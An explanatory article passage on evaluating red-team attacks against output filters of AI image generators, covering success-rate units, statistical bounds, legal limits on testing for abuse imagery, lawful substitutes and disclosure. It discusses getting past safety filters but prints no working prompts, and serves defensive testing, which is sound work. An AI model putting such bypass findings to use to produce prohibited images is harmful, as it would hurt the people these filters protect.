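It helps to split the budget into a search stage and a final stage, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did. After the search, the testers freeze their best approaches, apply them to new prompts, and calculate the success rate from this final stage alone. If they pooled the two stages, the rate would depend on how long they spent on ideas that failed.

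People then check the apparent successes, since automated judges can be wrong by a wide margin. They should also check a random sample of the images that the judge did not flag. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 2,000 images that passed the filter, and people confirm that 40 of those are violations. If people also find two violations in a random sample of 190 from the other 1,900, the judge probably missed about 20, which would bring the true total to about 60.

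The developer has to retest after any change to the filter, the generator, the policy or the other safeguards. Rerunning the old attacks shows whether a fix blocks them, but the testers also need a new budget to adapt their attacks, as Mindgard did after OpenAI's fix. A new generator can make an old result obsolete even if the filter stays the same.

### A sample report

Here is a short report on an invented output filter for a hosted image generator.

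| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Policy | Prohibits explicit nudity of adults and graphic gore |
| Attacker | A paying customer who knows how the filter works but controls only the prompt |
| System | Filter version 3 at a threshold of 0.60, with a prompt filter on and account suspension off |
| Ordinary errors at that threshold | Missed 40 of 1,000 prohibited pictures (4%) and blocked 150 of 10,000 permitted ones (1.5%) |
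| Search stage | Four testers, each with 1,500 image requests and 20 hours |
| Final stage | 500 new prompts with four image requests each, or 2,000 requests |
| Images that reached the output filter | 1,400, of which people judged 400 prohibited |
| Prohibited images that passed | 40, from 30 different prompts |
| Successful prompts by category | 6 of 250 for nudity (2.4%) and 24 of 250 for gore (9.6%) |
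| Plain requests with no attack | 5 of 500 prompts succeeded (1%) |
| Cost | $4,320 for 8,000 requests at 4 cents each and 80 hours at $50, or $108 per prohibited image that passed |

The headline depends on what the company counts as an attempt:

| Unit of an attempt | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image request | 40 | 2,000 | 2% |
| One image that reached the output filter | 40 | 1,400 | 2.9% |
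| One prompt, with four image requests | 30 | 500 | 6% |
| One prohibited image that reached the output filter | 40 | 400 | 10% |
| One tester with the full budget | 4 | 4 | 100% |

All five rates are correct. The company might prefer to advertise 2%, while a rival could report that every tester got past the filter. If the testers had requested only one image per prompt, the rate per prompt would have been about 2% instead of 6%, so readers also need to know how many images were requested per prompt.

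The output filter's own miss rate rose from 4% on ordinary prohibited pictures to 10% on those the attackers produced. To calculate this rate, people have to label the images the filter blocked as well as those it passed. The developer can do that, but outsiders testing a hosted service never see the blocked images.

The 6% is also an average of rates that differ fourfold between nudity and gore, so the 9.6% is more relevant to a company that cares mainly about gore. The cost per success is misleading too, because nearly all of the $4,320 was spent finding approaches that worked. The 2,000 requests in the final stage cost only $80, or $2 per prohibited image, which is closer to what someone copying a published method would pay.

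### What no successes can show

Suppose that none of 300 attempts had succeeded. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A success rate above about 1% is therefore unlikely. For N attempts without a success, this upper limit is approximately 3/N, which gives 3% for 100 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000.

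The upper bound is too low if the attempts aren't independent. If the 300 images came from ten prompts with 30 images each, and images from the same prompt always passed or failed together, the test would amount to only ten attempts. The upper bound would then be 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%. In real tests, results from the same prompt are usually partly correlated, so a report should give the number of different prompts and approaches as well as the number of images.

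The bound also applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. Three hundred failures with one approach tell us almost nothing about an approach nobody thought of. A developer who wants to claim that skilled attackers fail has to count attackers instead of images. If ten independent teams each spent the full budget and failed, the chance that another team like them would succeed could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 teams, which nobody is likely to pay for. Testing can therefore provide only limited evidence that a filter will stop a determined attacker, although it can provide strong evidence that it won't.

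### Images that testers may not make

A tester who tries to make a generator produce child sexual abuse material could commit the crime that the filter is meant to prevent. In November 2025, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

The UK has since legislated for authorised testing. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, allows ministers to create legal defences for people they authorise to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The section protects no one until ministers have written regulations, both Houses of Parliament have approved them, and ministers have authorised the testers. In November 2026, *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on open research problems,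 still listed ways to check tests on real material under section 111 as future work.

According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers will be able to authorise testers, including AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which fights child sexual abuse imagery online. The regulations could charge testers fees, impose conditions on them and make breaking those conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the testers' legal defence can also cover extreme pornography and nonconsensual intimate images of adults, which matters for testing the filters on image editors such as Grok's.

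It is less clear how far the defence would help someone testing an output filter by itself. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) defines the permitted activity as testing whether a technology can create prohibited material or help someone create it. Testing a whole image generator clearly fits that definition, but running a classifier on a stored collection of illegal images may not, because the classifier creates nothing.

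The US had no federal protection for such testers in September 2025, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their possession laws, but a tester there could still break stricter federal law. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow "safe harbour" to protect companies that test their models in good faith. In January 2026, Pfefferkorn was still calling for hearings on what it should cover, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

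The Justice Department could instead promise not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. One objection to any exemption is that offenders might pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting it to a company's employees and contractors, but this would leave out independent researchers, who have less reason to play down what they find.

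Each EU country has its own criminal law on this material, within minimum standards set by a 2011 directive. The directive applies to producing or possessing it "without right", which leaves countries some room for exceptions. Testers therefore have to check the law wherever they work. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, warns that developers, researchers and company representatives can face legal risk for providing a model that others misuse. Content moderation and the model's intended purpose can affect that risk. The EU's new requirement for reasonable safety measures gives developers a stronger reason to test their safeguards, but they still need a lawful way to do it.

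### Lawful substitutes

Testers usually replace the illegal material with something that shares some of its features. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* gives adult nudity and harmless pictures of children as examples. For nonconsensual intimate images, testers can use pictures of adults who have agreed to take part.

A tester could measure separately how often an output filter detects adult nudity and how often it recognises children in ordinary photographs. Suppose it detects 95% of the nudity and recognises 90% of the children. If it must detect both to block an image, and these rates hold for illegal images, it would catch between 85% and 90% of them, depending on how much its errors overlap. But the rates may not hold. A service that blocks all explicit images, whatever the person's age, avoids part of this problem because its filter doesn't need to judge age.

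Another substitute tests the generator. Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, reasons that a model that can draw both children and nude adults can probably combine the two, so developers might try to remove one of them from the training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tests this approach with a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described early results of such research to Mithani. The model could still draw a child wearing glasses after the team had automatically removed about 94% of the images of children. This is evidence against relying on filtered training data alone, but it doesn't measure how well an output filter works.

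*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes a way to assess, without generating any images, whether someone has specialised a model for child sexual abuse material. A platform such as Hugging Face could use a method like this to find dangerous models. The method can't measure a filter's false-negative rate, because it produces no images for the filter to check.

Substitutes also need precautions. *Evaluation without Generation* used adult sexual images collected from the internet, after screening them with Thorn's detection software and removing anything it flagged as possible abuse material. In tests of adult nudity, testers should specify people who are clearly adults. They should also agree with a lawyer beforehand on what to do if an illegal image appears by accident.

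The best way to check a substitute is to have an authorised organisation run the same test on real material and return only the counts. Thorn already depends on partners who are legally allowed to store and review such material, and one of its engineers told Mithani that waiting for their feedback slows the work. If the two sets of results matched for several filters, developers would have good reason to trust the substitute for routine tests, but researchers don't yet know when they will match.

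### What to disclose

Before publishing, testers should send the developer enough detail to reproduce the attack, including the prompts, the dates, the version tested and, where the law allows testers to keep and share them, the resulting images. They should also agree on a publication date with the developer and offer to retest the fix. A deadline is useful because developers don't always respond, as Mindgard apparently found with OpenAI.

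Software security has coordinating centres that receive reports of flaws and pass them to the affected companies. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* notes that no equivalent exists for misuse of generative AI. It is unclear whom a researcher should notify when a weakness affects many services, or how the recipient can confirm the report without making illegal images. A weakness in a widely used open classifier is especially hard to fix, because the developer can release a new version but can't update the copies others have downloaded.

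A public report can include everything in the sample above, so that businesses relying on the filter know what it covers, without revealing any prompts. Publishing a working attack mostly helps people who want to use it. Kharlapenko and colleagues contacted the affected companies before publishing and plan to release their code, their local test system and their criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury. They are withholding the successful prompts and strategies, the unsafe images and the criteria for hate and suicide, which they consider easier to misuse.

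A second team could examine the withheld prompts and images under a confidentiality agreement and publish its own count of the violations. The attack would stay private, and readers would not have to trust the people who designed it.

### Who should run the test?

Developers can see far more than outsiders. They know the filter's scores and thresholds, and they can count the images that reached it and label the ones it blocked. Only OpenAI could have produced its figures on how its prompt and image layers overlap. But developers also choose the prompts, the grader and which results to publish, and they benefit if the attack fails.

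Outsiders have less reason to protect the product, but companies can prevent them from testing it properly. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. None of the seven leading developers it covers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The brief proposes that developers adopt their own safe harbours for good-faith testing. These would address account suspensions, but a company can't exempt researchers from criminal law.

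If the company bans a tester after 100 requests, the test measures the filter and the account monitoring together. That helps estimate what an ordinary attacker could do, but it doesn't show how the filter would perform against someone with many accounts. Testers therefore need accounts exempt from bans to measure the filter alone, and ordinary accounts to measure it together with the monitoring.

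White Circle, the company behind Kharlapenko and colleagues' attack, wants governments to require independent tests, according to Watson. As a security company, it could gain business from such a rule, but its argument is still sound because neither a developer nor a security company is neutral about the result. The most convincing test would give outsiders the same access as the developer, with a protocol both sides fix in advance and a commitment to publish the result whatever it is. Developers could still run their own tests after each update, because waiting for an outside team would leave a new weakness open for longer.
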